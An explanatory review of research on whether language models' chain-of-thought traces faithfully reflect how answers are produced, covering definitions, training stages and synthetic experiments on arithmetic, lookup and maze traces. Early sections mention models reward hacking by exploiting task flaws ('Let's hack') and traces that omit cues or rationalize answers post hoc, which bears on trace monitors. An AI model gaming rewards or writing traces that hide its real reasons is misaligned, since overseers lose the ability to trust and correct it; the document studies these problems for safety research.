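# Do synthetic reasoning traces capture what makes language models' reasoning unfaithful?

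## What a faithful reasoning trace is and what a synthetic setup assumes

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. The trace is faithful if it correctly represents what produced the answer. Faithfulness is hard to establish in a large model, because nobody can look up the cause of an answer among billions of parameters. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on synthetic traces, which a program writes by known rules, and study how unfaithful reasoning develops in those models. Large language models go through kinds of training that these small models mostly do not, and they receive messier prompts, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to them.

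### A trace and its readers

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the school problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model given this problem and told to think step by step typically writes that the perimeter is the sum of the three sides, that 5² + 12² = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. It then answers 30 cm.

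Writing out the reasoning steps often improves a model's answer. It also lets an expert check the steps one by one and a programmer find the line where an error came in. For AI safety, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose monitors, which are systems that read traces and flag signs of misbehaviour. They point out that models which exploit a flaw in a task have often written the plan into the trace, in words as plain as "Let's hack". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) is also hopeful about monitoring but warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity.

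Researchers also rely on traces. Barez and colleagues estimated that in 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, a central claim depends on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. They used a language model to classify the papers, so the figure is approximate.

### Faithful and convincing are different things

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

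Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find some input where it differs from the model's computation. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a trace need not describe every internal operation, but must identify the causally important factors and correctly explain how they led to the answer.

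Two parts of this definition matter most for what follows.

- Causal dependence: the answer changes when someone changes the content of the trace.
- Completeness: the trace names the factors that decided the answer, including any cues in the prompt.

Barez and colleagues list two further criteria. One is that each step be relevant, which is close to causal dependence applied line by line. The other is soundness, meaning the reasoning is correct by ordinary standards. They do not insist on soundness, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

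### One property without the other

The triangle example shows that an answer can depend on a trace that is incomplete. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Suppose an experimenter changes the 32 in the trace to 30, lets the model answer from the edited text, and gets 30. Then the answer depended on the trace. But the trace was incomplete because it left out the hint, and a reader would conclude that the model had made an addition error.

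Now suppose the trace reads, "The question gives the total as 32 cm, so that is the figure to use." This trace is complete, because a reader learns exactly what decided the answer. Yet the answer may not depend on it. If the hint fixed the answer before the model wrote anything, the experimenter can edit or delete the trace and still get 32. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between whether a trace influences the answer and whether it is honest about cues, and they object to any definition of faithfulness that rests on causal dependence alone.

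A trace can also lack both. A model may have seen the 5-12-13 triangle so often in training that it produces 30 at once, yet it may still write out the steps using Pythagoras' theorem. Every step and the answer are correct, so correctness is weak evidence of faithfulness. Such a trace is a post-hoc rationalization, because it justifies an answer already settled by something else. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a trace does not cause the answer just because it is written first. They add that a post-hoc trace can still be faithful. The trace that openly credits the hint is an example.

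Users also don't always want the answer to depend causally on the trace. If someone inserts a wrong step into the trace and the model still answers correctly, the user gets what they need, even though the trace doesn't explain how the model reached the answer.

Researchers classify the same trace differently. Barez and colleagues count the copied "32 cm" as a failure of causal dependence because, in their view, the written steps are not the fundamental reasons for the answer, but the same trace could pass the editing test above. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and a shortcut that bypasses it. They call a trace *C* complete if the prompt *P* adds almost no information about the answer *A* once the trace is known, or *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. The copied line is complete by that standard,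 since anyone who reads "= 32 cm" can predict the answer, even though the line does not mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace must leave things out because it compresses a computation spread over a whole network into a few sentences. A hint that the trace never mentions can still act through the steps it does contain. They would call such a trace incomplete, but not unfaithful on that evidence alone. Part of this dispute is about the word "faithful", and reporting causal dependence and completeness separately mostly resolves that part. Which property matters then depends on how the trace is used. Causal dependence is enough for someone who wants to know whether the written steps affected the answer, but a monitor looking for the reason behind a bad action needs the trace to mention that reason.

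### How language models are trained

Four stages of training recur in the evidence. Developers do not all use every stage, and they sometimes mix or repeat them.

In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly written by people. Korbak and colleagues say this stage is why models tend to use words in a trace roughly as people do.

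Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but applies it to good responses to prompts, often with worked reasoning included. In distillation, a common variant, a stronger model writes the responses and a weaker model learns to reproduce its traces.

Preference tuning starts from judgments about which of several responses is better. The developer usually trains a second model to predict those judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. When an ordinary chat model writes its reasoning steps as part of its response, preference tuning pushes those steps to look helpful and harmless, as it does the rest of the response.

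Outcome reinforcement learning rewards the correctness of the final answer and nothing in the trace. The model writes a trace and an answer to a problem with a checkable solution, a program checks the answer, and the update makes the whole successful text more probable. In one of the training tasks of Jia and colleagues, a numerically correct answer to an arithmetic problem earns a reward of 1, whatever the steps look like. Models trained extensively in this way are called reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues compare the traces of these models to a network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the result. A model therefore has no direct incentive to hide anything in such a trace or to keep it readable.

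### What a synthetic generator fixes

Knowing these stages does not show why a particular model gave a particular answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) and *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) both start from the fact that the decision process cannot be observed directly, so researchers must judge faithfulness by proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for it. The proxies rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. Human judgment does not solve this problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them.

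A synthetic generator, a program that produces artificial questions, traces and answers, avoids part of this difficulty. For the triangle problem, a generator could pick two legs from a list, say 5 and 12, and write them down as the question. It would then compute the hypotenuse, write the sum 5 + 12 + 13 as the trace, and add the numbers to get the answer, 30. In a fixed share of examples, it could also replace the 13 with a random number and leave the answer unchanged, which lets the experimenter control how often the trace is wrong. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, use this type of generator for short arithmetic expressions, with separate error rates for the question and the written step.

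The experimenter thus chooses the rules, the format of the trace and the amount of noise, and has the correct trace for every question. This allows a clean test of whether a trained model uses its written steps. The experimenter changes the 13 in the model's trace to 20 and lets the model finish. A model that computes its answer from the written step will give 37 (stepwise reasoning), while one that ignores the step and computes from the question will give 30 (skip-step reasoning). Experimenters rarely have two such exact predictions to compare when they test an ordinary language model on an ordinary question.

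The generator fixes the cause of each answer in the training data, but a model may learn a different route to the same answer. Wang and colleagues point out that when the data has no noise, a model could learn to compute from the step, from the question or from some mixture, and predict the data perfectly in each case. Ground truth about the model itself, meaning independent knowledge of what caused its answer, still requires an intervention like the changed hypotenuse. The generator makes the outcome of that intervention easy to interpret.

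### What the generator leaves out

Deployed language models meet at least four pressures, features of training or prompting that may make an unfaithful trace more likely.

1. Their training text contains many explanations whose authors already had the answer, and the models learn to write in the same way.
2. Prompts contain misleading cues, such as a user's opinion or a stray hint, that can decide the answer without appearing in the trace.
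3. Outcome reinforcement learning pays the same for a correct answer whether or not the trace led to it.
4. Some training rewards or penalizes the wording of the trace, directly or through ratings of the text around it, and so favours traces that look good to whoever does the scoring.

A generator that writes a correct trace and then an answer contains none of these by default. It works from question to step to answer, so the data contain no explanations written to fit a known result. The question contains only two legs. Training on the output is plain next-token prediction, with no reward for the answer alone. That training does shape the wording of the trace, but it favours the correct steps and doesn't depend on a reader's approval.

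Researchers can add the missing pressures to a synthetic setup, but they have to do so deliberately. Noise already weakens the link between step and answer. In the corrupted triangle examples, a wrong hypotenuse appears alongside a correct perimeter, so a model that relies on the written step will predict those answers badly. Wang and colleagues also try a variant in which some problems contain a number, such as a multiplier of zero, that often reveals the answer, and they treat it as the counterpart of a cue in a prompt. They leave reinforcement learning to future work.

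How much a result about artificial traces can support a claim about language models depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues draw practical advice on fine-tuning from their small transformers, but in the same paper they warn against generalizing beyond the synthetic task. If a small transformer turns to skip-step reasoning under next-token prediction alone, then none of the four pressures is necessary for it, however artificial the data are. To say that the same mechanism explains unfaithful traces in a deployed model, one would have to show that its ingredients are present in that model's training and that the other pressures do not outweigh them. A small model that reasons faithfully without any of the pressures is even weaker evidence about a deployed model, which never operates under those conditions.

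## Small transformers trained on noisy arithmetic and lookup traces

When training traces sometimes pair a wrong step with a right answer, training can push a model to stop relying on the step. Wang and colleagues measured how much of this noise makes a small transformer ignore the step it has just written, and when during training this happens. Their models are trained only on next-token prediction, so any unfaithfulness must come from the data and the way networks learn.

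### One step of arithmetic, with errors

Every training example is a chain made of a question, one written step and an answer:

*a* × *b* − *c* → *d* − *c* → *o*

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and the arithmetic is modulo 97, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock (97 becomes 0, and −1 becomes 96). The generator picks *a*, *b* and *c* at random, sets *d* to the product of *a* and *b*, and works out the answer *o*. The second operator can also be a plus. One possible chain is

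2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The generator then adds two kinds of error. With probability ε₁ (prompt noise), it replaces *a* or *b* in the question with a random number. With probability ε₂ (step noise), it replaces *d*. The answer always stays correct for the original question. The training data may therefore include 2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 → 96, where the step is wrong, or 2 × 31 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where the question is wrong. Wang and colleagues use this noise to represent errors in large text collections and the vagueness of ordinary language about mathematical objects.

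The researchers' standard model has 3 layers and trains for 16 passes over 2 million examples, in 62,500 updates of 512 examples each. Training takes about 50 minutes on a single GPU, so they could train a new model for every combination of noise rates.

One of their two main measurements is the inconsistency ratio, the share of chains with a wrong step that still end in the right answer. There are plenty of wrong steps to study because the researchers sample from the model's predicted probabilities, and a model that has learned the noise will write a wrong *d* about as often as the generator did. A high ratio suggests that the model didn't get the answer from the step, but it doesn't prove this, because the ratio is measured without changing the step to see whether the answer changes.

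To measure the interventional non-flip rate, the researchers let the model write its step, replace *d* with a random number and check whether the model's most probable answer stays the same. If they change 18 to 40 in the chain above, a stepwise model computes 40 − 19 and answers 21, while a skip-step model works from 2 × 9 − 19 and still answers 96. Over many questions, the rate is close to 0 for a perfectly stepwise model and equals 1 for a perfectly skip-step one, so it directly tests whether the answer causally depends on the step. The task hardly tests completeness, because the question contains no outside cue that the step could leave out.

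### A threshold in the noise

Wang and colleagues trained models at four levels of prompt noise, from 0.01 to 0.5, and eight levels of step noise, from 0.001 to 0.9. At each level of prompt noise, both measurements stayed close to 0 until step noise passed a critical value, then rose steeply. They were also close to 0 with no noise.

Clean data fit both kinds of reasoning equally well, so accuracy can't explain why the models trained without noise tended to use the step. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Computing the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. There are also far fewer possible written steps to learn (2 × 97², or 18,818) than possible questions (2 × 97³, or about 1.8 million). In a training set of 2 million chains, each step appears about a hundred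 times and each question about once.

The same bias would explain why the critical value is higher than the level of prompt noise. In a blog post about the paper, co-author Zhong points out that the models still follow the step when it is slightly noisier than the question.

To test the explanation, the researchers made the question harder but kept the step as easy as before. With questions of the form (*a* + *b*) × *c* − *d* and a modulus of 29, the models tolerated more step noise before they switched to bypassing the step. Simplicity bias predicts this result, since bypassing the step had become harder to learn.

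In a more revealing control, Wang and colleagues swapped the first two expressions in noiseless chains, so that the model read *d* − *c* first, then wrote *a* × *b* − *c*, then answered. The answer still followed *d* − *c*. Their measure of how strongly the predictions react to a change in *d* was 24.7 in the normal order and 26.0 after the swap. The paper's table and text report the inconsistency ratios for this control in opposite directions, so those ratios are of little use. In the swapped chain, following *d* − *c* means ignoring the expression in the middle, so the same preference that makes the ordinary model look faithful makes the swapped model unfaithful. These models learn to use the easier expression, which happens to be the written step in the standard task.

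### Why noise decides the outcome

A short calculation shows that simplicity can delay the switch to skip-step reasoning, but the noise rates determine which way of answering works better in the end.

Suppose the question and the written step point to different answers. At least one of them contains an error. The step is the sound one if the generator damaged the question and left the step alone, which has probability ε₁(1 − ε₂). The question is the sound one with probability ε₂(1 − ε₁). So the odds of the step being right, against the question being right, are

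ε₁(1 − ε₂) : ε₂(1 − ε₁)

With prompt noise ε₁ = 0.01 and step noise ε₂ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the step are 0.009 to 0.099, or 1 to 11. The odds are even when the two noise levels are equal, and they favour the step only when ε₂ is smaller than ε₁. In the remaining cases, which have probability ε₁ε₂, the generator has damaged both expressions, and neither gives the right answer except by luck.

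In the edited chain, 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19, a model trained on noisy data cannot distinguish the experimenter's edit from one of the generator's errors. At noise rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the best prediction gives about 91% of the probability to 96, about 8% to 21, and the rest to all other numbers, much as a careful person would treat a misprint in a textbook solution.

The trained models come close to this ideal. Wang and colleagues compared their model's predictions with the best possible ones throughout training, and at these noise rates the difference shrank towards zero. A model that skips the step is therefore using the evidence well. It still fails the test of causal dependence, and a reader who thinks the answer came from the written step will be wrong about the model. But this is a poor example of post-hoc rationalization, because nothing in training favours steps that make the answer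 look justified. The model writes the step that the generator would probably have written, errors included, and a wrong step makes a right answer look worse.

The calculation also depends on errors in the step never carrying through to the answer, which is how the generator works in all these experiments. When a person makes a mistake in the middle of a sum, the final result is usually wrong too. If the generator had recomputed the answer from the wrong step, the step would predict the answer perfectly at any noise level, and there would be no reason to skip it. The threshold is therefore a finding about data that pairs wrong steps with right answers.

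### Phases of training

A single model can go through several ways of reasoning during training. At noise rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the model learns the format of the chain within about the first 1,000 updates. It then reasons stepwise and gets about 90% of the answers right, which is the share of chains with an undamaged step. In the mixed phase that follows, accuracy stays flat. The model answers with confidence when question and step agree, but spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they disagree. In the last phase, the model uses skip-step reasoning, and accuracy rises to about 99%, the share of undamaged questions.

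The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data, falls throughout. It is possible to work out roughly what each phase should cost from the noise rates alone. A model that relies only on the step, and allows for the chance that the step is wrong, has an average loss on the answer of

−(1 − ε₂) ln(1 − ε₂) − ε₂ ln(ε₂ / 96)

For a model that relies only on the question, ε₁ replaces ε₂. A model that guesses uniformly whenever the two disagree has a loss of (ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂) ln 97. The table gives the results for the three noise settings where the researchers followed training most closely. Lower is better. The figures ignore coincidences, such as a random replacement that equals the original number.

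| Way of answering | ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.1 | ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.1 | ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the step only | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Uniform guess when question and step disagree | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| From the question only | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Best possible | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

In the left-hand column, every change of phase lowers the loss, from 0.78 to 0.50 to 0.10. The mixed phase can be progress even though it gets no more answers right, because the model stops being confidently wrong. In the right-hand column, relying on the step alone already brings the loss close to the lowest possible, and the model trained at those rates did end up stepwise.

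The result with equal noise is harder to explain. The model trained with both noise rates at 0.1 stayed in the mixed phase until the end of training. In their main text, Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that combining both expressions gives the smallest loss. That is true of the best combination, but a near-uniform guess is far from it. When the question and step disagree at these noise rates, one of the two candidate answers is right about 95% of the time, so a model should give each candidate a probability of about 47%, rather than the 1% it gets from a uniform guess. Their appendix has a more convincing explanation. They report there that the model never reached the best predictions, and suggest that it was stuck in a local minimum or at a saddle point, where small changes to the network bring little or no improvement. A strictly uniform guess would have a slightly higher loss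 than ignoring one of the expressions (0.87 against 0.78), so the trained model's predictions are probably less uniform than the idealized description of this phase implies.

The mixed phase also makes the threshold harder to interpret. If someone edits the step of a model in this phase, a confident right answer becomes close to a random guess, so the answer nearly always changes. The non-flip rate should then be near 0, as it is for a stepwise model, even though the answer also depends on the question. The inconsistency ratio doesn't detect this dependence either. Low values of both measurements below the critical noise level are therefore good evidence that the models had not begun to skip the step, but weaker evidence that they relied on the step alone.

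Wang and colleagues also examined the network's internal states. During the mixed phase, these states differed increasingly between consistent and inconsistent chains, and the difference then shrank as skip-step reasoning took over. They call this implicit self-verification and suggest that it is a basis for language models' ability to check their own work. Some signal of this kind is expected, because a model must compare the question with the step to respond to a disagreement between them. The link to language models that stop and correct themselves in writing is a conjecture.

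The phases appeared again with a modulus of 83 and with parentheses around the product. A 5-layer model went through the early phases so quickly that the temporary rise in uncertainty disappeared, but the rise returned when the researchers made the task larger by raising the modulus to 113. The random seed made a bigger difference. Models trained on data with the same noise rates changed phase at different times, and some finished in different phases, so a single run near the threshold provides little evidence.

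### The shortcut test

In the variant of the task that stands in for a cue in the prompt, the chains take the form

(*a* − *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → *o*

with a modulus of 38, and with a plus in place of the minus in half of them. Wang and colleagues treat the multipliers 0, 2 and 19 as shortcuts, on the grounds that the answer is then very likely to be 0. For a multiplier of 0 it always is. For 19 it is 0 half of the time, and for 2 only about 5% of the time, so the last of these is barely a shortcut at all.

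The paper reports this result inconsistently. According to the main text, the non-flip rate is lower on the shortcut questions, indicating more skip-step reasoning. But by the paper's own definition, a lower rate means that the answer depends more on the step. The figure caption describes a rate that becomes large early in training. In the appendix, the inconsistency ratio is higher on shortcut questions and the predictions react less to changes in *d*, both of which suggest weaker dependence on the step. "Lower" in the main text is therefore most likely a mistake for "higher".

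Even in the corrected direction, the result doesn't show that the models exploited the shortcut. If *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *d* is, so a perfectly stepwise model will keep its answer when *d* is replaced. If *c* is 19, only whether *d* is odd or even matters, so half of all random replacements leave the answer unchanged. Averaged over the three multipliers, a perfectly stepwise model would have a non-flip rate of about 52%, compared with about 8% on questions of all kinds. The other two measurements have the same problem. A convincing test would count only edits that change the value of the written step, or look for a rate well above 52%. Shortcuts may well encourage small transformers to skip steps, but this experiment can't distinguish that from the effect of the multipliers on the answer.

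### Lookup tasks without noise

A model can give right answers with wrong steps even when its training data contain no errors. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) found that a 12-layer transformer did this for a period early in training.

The questions concern a made-up database of 1,000 entities. In the comparison task, the model reads an attribute and several names and must pick, for example, the tallest of Alice, Bob and Chloe. The trace lists their three heights (65, 72, 68), and the answer, Bob, comes after the trace. In the sorting task, the model puts the entities in order. In the intersection task, it finds the one entity that meets several conditions. In the composition task, it follows a chain of relations, for example from Alice to her employer, to the city of its headquarters, to the country.

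The training data contain every fact in the database, but the questions that combine several facts involve only 90% of the entities. Pengmei and colleagues test on questions about the other 10%, so a model has to apply a general procedure to facts from its training data. Training ran for up to 200,000 updates.

Training on traces often improved accuracy substantially. Models trained with traces sorted three held-out entities with 92% accuracy, compared with 18% for models trained on answers alone. On composition, the figures were 100% and 0%. No trace format helped with intersection. In one version, the model listed the candidates for each condition perfectly but named the right entity only about 1% of the time.

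Pengmei and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the accuracy of the final answer minus the accuracy of the full sequence, which counts as correct only if both the trace and the answer are right. They report this gap for comparison and sorting tasks. It starts near zero, grows to a peak, then closes late in training. When the question has more entities, the gap peaks higher and closes later. They conclude that the model learns a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the trace.

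Some of the delay is just slower learning. The researchers fit each accuracy curve with

Acc(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k*(log₁₀ *t* − log₁₀ *t*₀)))

where *t* is the number of updates, *L* the highest accuracy, *k* the steepness of the curve and *t*₀ the point at which accuracy reaches half of *L*. In sorting with the fewest multi-fact examples, *t*₀ moves from 86,000 updates for three entities to 148,000 for four and 200,000 for five. In the last case, the model is only halfway up the curve when training ends.

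The shortcut is harder to establish from the gap, because a model can use a wrong trace and still reach the right answer. If it writes Chloe's height as 70 instead of 68, Bob is still the tallest. A model that has learned only to pick one of the three names in the question will also be right a third of the time. In sorting, the answer score gives partial credit for each entity in the right place, but the full-sequence score does not, so a partly correct order widens the gap even if every value in the trace is right. Pengmei and colleagues also find that the accuracy of the written values rises faster than that of the answers, and infer that the model takes shortcuts although it has the knowledge to answer without them. The same pattern could come from a model that uses its values but makes mistakes in comparing them, and sometimes gets the right answer when a value is wrong.

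They also used causal tracing, which gets closer to measuring causal dependence. They ran the model on a question, replaced its internal state at one position with the state from a run on an altered question, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In composition, this revealed a clear chain of dependence through the middle and upper layers. In comparison and sorting, the models trained with traces showed no clear dependence on any single position. The answer might depend on several written values together, which changing one position at a time could miss. So it is still uncertain whether these models came to use their traces, even though the gap had closed.

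### Does longer training help?

Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged next-token training, especially fine-tuning on reasoning traces, may make a model less faithful, whereas Pengmei and colleagues recommend prolonged training so that traces and answers become consistent.

Most of the disagreement between the arithmetic and lookup results comes from the noise. In the lookup data, the trace and the answer never conflict, and further training makes both more accurate. The arithmetic models also learn to follow the step in the trace when their data are clean. They abandon it when it is clearly less reliable than the question, because with longer training they learn a harder rule that predicts the answers better. So the arithmetic experiments don't justify stopping early on clean traces, and more training may not repair a model trained on noisy ones, even though it helped in the lookup experiments.

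The papers also measure different things. Suppose an arithmetic model has switched completely to skip-step reasoning at noise rates of 0.01 and 0.1. If an experimenter always picks the model's most probable output, it should get both the step and the answer right on almost every undamaged question. The gap that Pengmei and colleagues use would then be close to zero, and only editing the step would show that the answer doesn't depend on it. If the experimenter samples from the model's probabilities instead, about one step in ten will be wrong while most answers are still right, so the gap will be roughly ten percentage points. A closing gap means traces and answers are becoming correct together, which can happen with either kind of reasoning.

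In both papers, measuring faithfulness only at the end of training would have missed much of how it changed. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) also tracks faithfulness over the course of training, but for latent reasoning, where a model carries out its intermediate steps in hidden states instead of writing them out.

It is unclear how far these findings apply beyond small models. Wang and colleagues call for extensive tests on language models before anyone bases policy or deployment decisions on their results. Zhong proposes that low-noise traces may turn pattern-matching models into ones that reason causally, but says he has not tested this outside the arithmetic task. Pengmei and colleagues studied only one size of transformer and did not examine the effect of large-scale pretraining on ordinary language. Architecture also matters, since a Mamba model they trained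 with a matching number of parameters failed on held-out comparison questions with or without traces.

The arithmetic results give anyone who fine-tunes a language model on reasoning traces a reason to check how often a wrong step appears in a trace with a right answer. Selecting traces by their final answer alone would keep these examples and discard the ones in which the error led to a wrong answer.

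## Small transformers trained on wrong or irrelevant search traces

In the arithmetic experiments, noise damaged some of the written steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that paired every problem with a trace from a different problem. These models found correct answers at least as often as models trained on the right traces. The researchers take this as evidence against reading the intermediate text of large language models as thoughts.

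### Mazes and a search algorithm

The task is to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls. It comes from "Beyond A*" (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers to write out the steps of a classic algorithm, A* search, before giving the path.

A* explores the maze outward from the start. For each cell *n* that it discovers, it adds the number of moves from the start, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the moves still needed, *h*(*n*):

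*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps discovered cells on an open list. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest *f* off the list ("closes" it) and adds that cell's free neighbours. When it closes the goal, it traces the path back to the start. This path is always a shortest one because the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

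The trace records these operations. The line "create 5 7 c3 c6" means that A* has discovered the cell (5, 7), which is three moves from the start and an estimated six from the goal. A matching "close" line follows if A* later takes the cell off the list.

Stechly and colleagues wrote a checker that replays a model's trace line by line. A single error makes the whole trace invalid, such as a line that creates a wall cell or closes a cell while another on the list has a lower *f*. They check the path separately and count it as correct if it runs through free cells to the goal.

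The models use the architecture of the language model Qwen2.5 0.5B but start from random weights. Their vocabulary has only 944 tokens, which reduces their size from half a billion parameters to about 380 million. In the first experiments, the researchers trained them on 50,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and tested them on 1,000 mazes of each of five types.

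| Test mazes | Correct paths, trained without traces | Correct paths, trained on correct traces | Share of those paths with a valid trace | Correct paths, trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 35.1% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 35.0% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 21.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
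| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.2% |

### Correct paths after invalid traces

Stechly and colleagues describe the link between valid traces and correct paths as loose. On the kind of maze used in training, though, only about 5% of the correct paths followed an invalid trace. The share was 18% on depth-first mazes and 96% in the caves, but the model solved only 25 of the 1,000 caves, so the 96% is based on very few cases.

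Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the paper under the same title, adding models trained on mazes with random walls. Between 7% and 19% of these models' correct paths came after an invalid trace, depending on the type of maze. The trace validity figures for a second run, with a different random seed, are probably shares of all mazes rather than of correct paths, because they all lie just below that run's accuracy figures. This would explain why they are much lower than the first run's, for example 43% instead of 89% on Wilson mazes.

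### Traces from the wrong maze

To make the swapped data, the researchers kept each maze with its correct path but shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each trace still had the right format, but it explored a different maze with a different start and goal. Models trained on this data never wrote a valid trace. On Wilson mazes, they still matched the models trained on correct traces, and in the caves they did much better. Of the models trained on mazes with random walls, the one given swapped traces solved 89% of new mazes of that type, while the one given correct traces solved 56%. The pattern held when the researchers changed the random seed or the shuffle.

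A swapped trace carries no information about the path, so a model has to work out the path from the maze itself. In the arithmetic task's terms, this is skip-step reasoning at maximum step noise. It is strong evidence that models trained on swapped traces don't get their paths from those traces, but it doesn't show what the other models do.

The models trained on correct traces may do worse than the swapped models because they rely on what they write. About a third of their traces contained a formatting error that stopped the checker from reading them, compared with 4% to 10% for the swapped models. If a model depends on a long trace, one error in it can make the path wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the swapped models' advantage would be a sign that the models trained on correct traces depend causally on the traces they write.

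It is harder to explain why an irrelevant trace helps more than no trace at all. Stechly and colleagues speculate that for a task *T* there is some additional text *PA* (a "prompt augmentation") that makes a model more likely to solve it:

P(the model solves *T* from *T* + *PA*) > P(the model solves *T* from *T* alone)

The additional text doesn't have to make sense to people. This describes the effect without saying why traces from other mazes produce it.

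The effect also has limits. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which Kambhampati, the senior researcher on the maze paper, co-authored, tested models with 124 million parameters on artificial school maths problems of up to 15 operations, the same range they were trained on. Models trained on swapped traces solved 82% of the problems overall, including nearly all of those with up to four operations. But their accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen, where models trained on correct traces still solved 99%. Always answering zero would score about 15%. Irrelevant traces were enough only for problems that the model could solve without relying on written steps, and on longer problems the content of the trace mattered a great deal.

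### Mixed data and reinforcement learning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that accuracy in the maze task is high when all traces are correct or all are swapped, and drops only when the two are mixed. Models trained with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the traces swapped solved 65%, 62% and 60% of Wilson mazes. The 50% and 52% in the table above come from a shorter training run, so they are not the all-correct and all-swapped results for this comparison. The researchers infer that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than the meaning of the traces.

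The dip also fits a different explanation. With consistent data, a model can learn one rule, either to use the trace or to ignore it. With mixed data, it needs both rules and a way to determine which one applies. If so, a model trained only on correct traces may well use them.

The researchers then trained the mixed models further with GRPO, a form of outcome reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. The table shows the results on Wilson mazes. The last column is the product of the two before it.

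| Swapped traces in the original data | Correct paths, before → after | Share of correct paths with a valid trace | Mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% | 55% → 76% |
| A half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% | 50% → 65% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% | 18% → 12% |

Accuracy rose every time, but trace validity rose in some models and fell in others. In the half-swapped model, a smaller share of correct paths had valid traces, but the model produced a correct path with a valid trace on more mazes than before. Only the model trained mostly on swapped traces produced fewer valid traces in absolute terms. Among models trained only on correct traces, the share of error-free traces rose from 43% to 48% in the one trained on Wilson mazes and fell from 40% to 33% in the one trained on random walls. Rewarding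 only the path therefore doesn't guarantee that traces will become valid, but it doesn't reliably make them worse either.

### Validity and faithfulness

The checker compares a trace with the rules of A*, not with the model's own computation, so it cannot measure faithfulness. Suppose a model closes two cells in the wrong order and then builds its path from the cells it has listed. The trace is invalid, but the path depends on it. Another model might find the path directly from the maze and write a valid A* trace without using it. The 5% of correct paths with invalid traces is therefore not a rate of unfaithfulness.

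In one school maths problem, two quantities, A and Q, both equal 21. The checker rejects a step that adds A to a third number where the problem requires Q, although the sum is the same. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces in which they had shuffled a tenth of the content. None of the resulting traces passed the check, yet accuracy on the hardest problems was 60%, compared with 58% for clean training. Most of each training trace was still intact, so the answers could depend heavily on traces that the checker rejects.

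With clean training, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems had an invalid trace. More than half of these traces contained no format or arithmetic errors, so checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed the fault. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure whether the trace is a faithful record.

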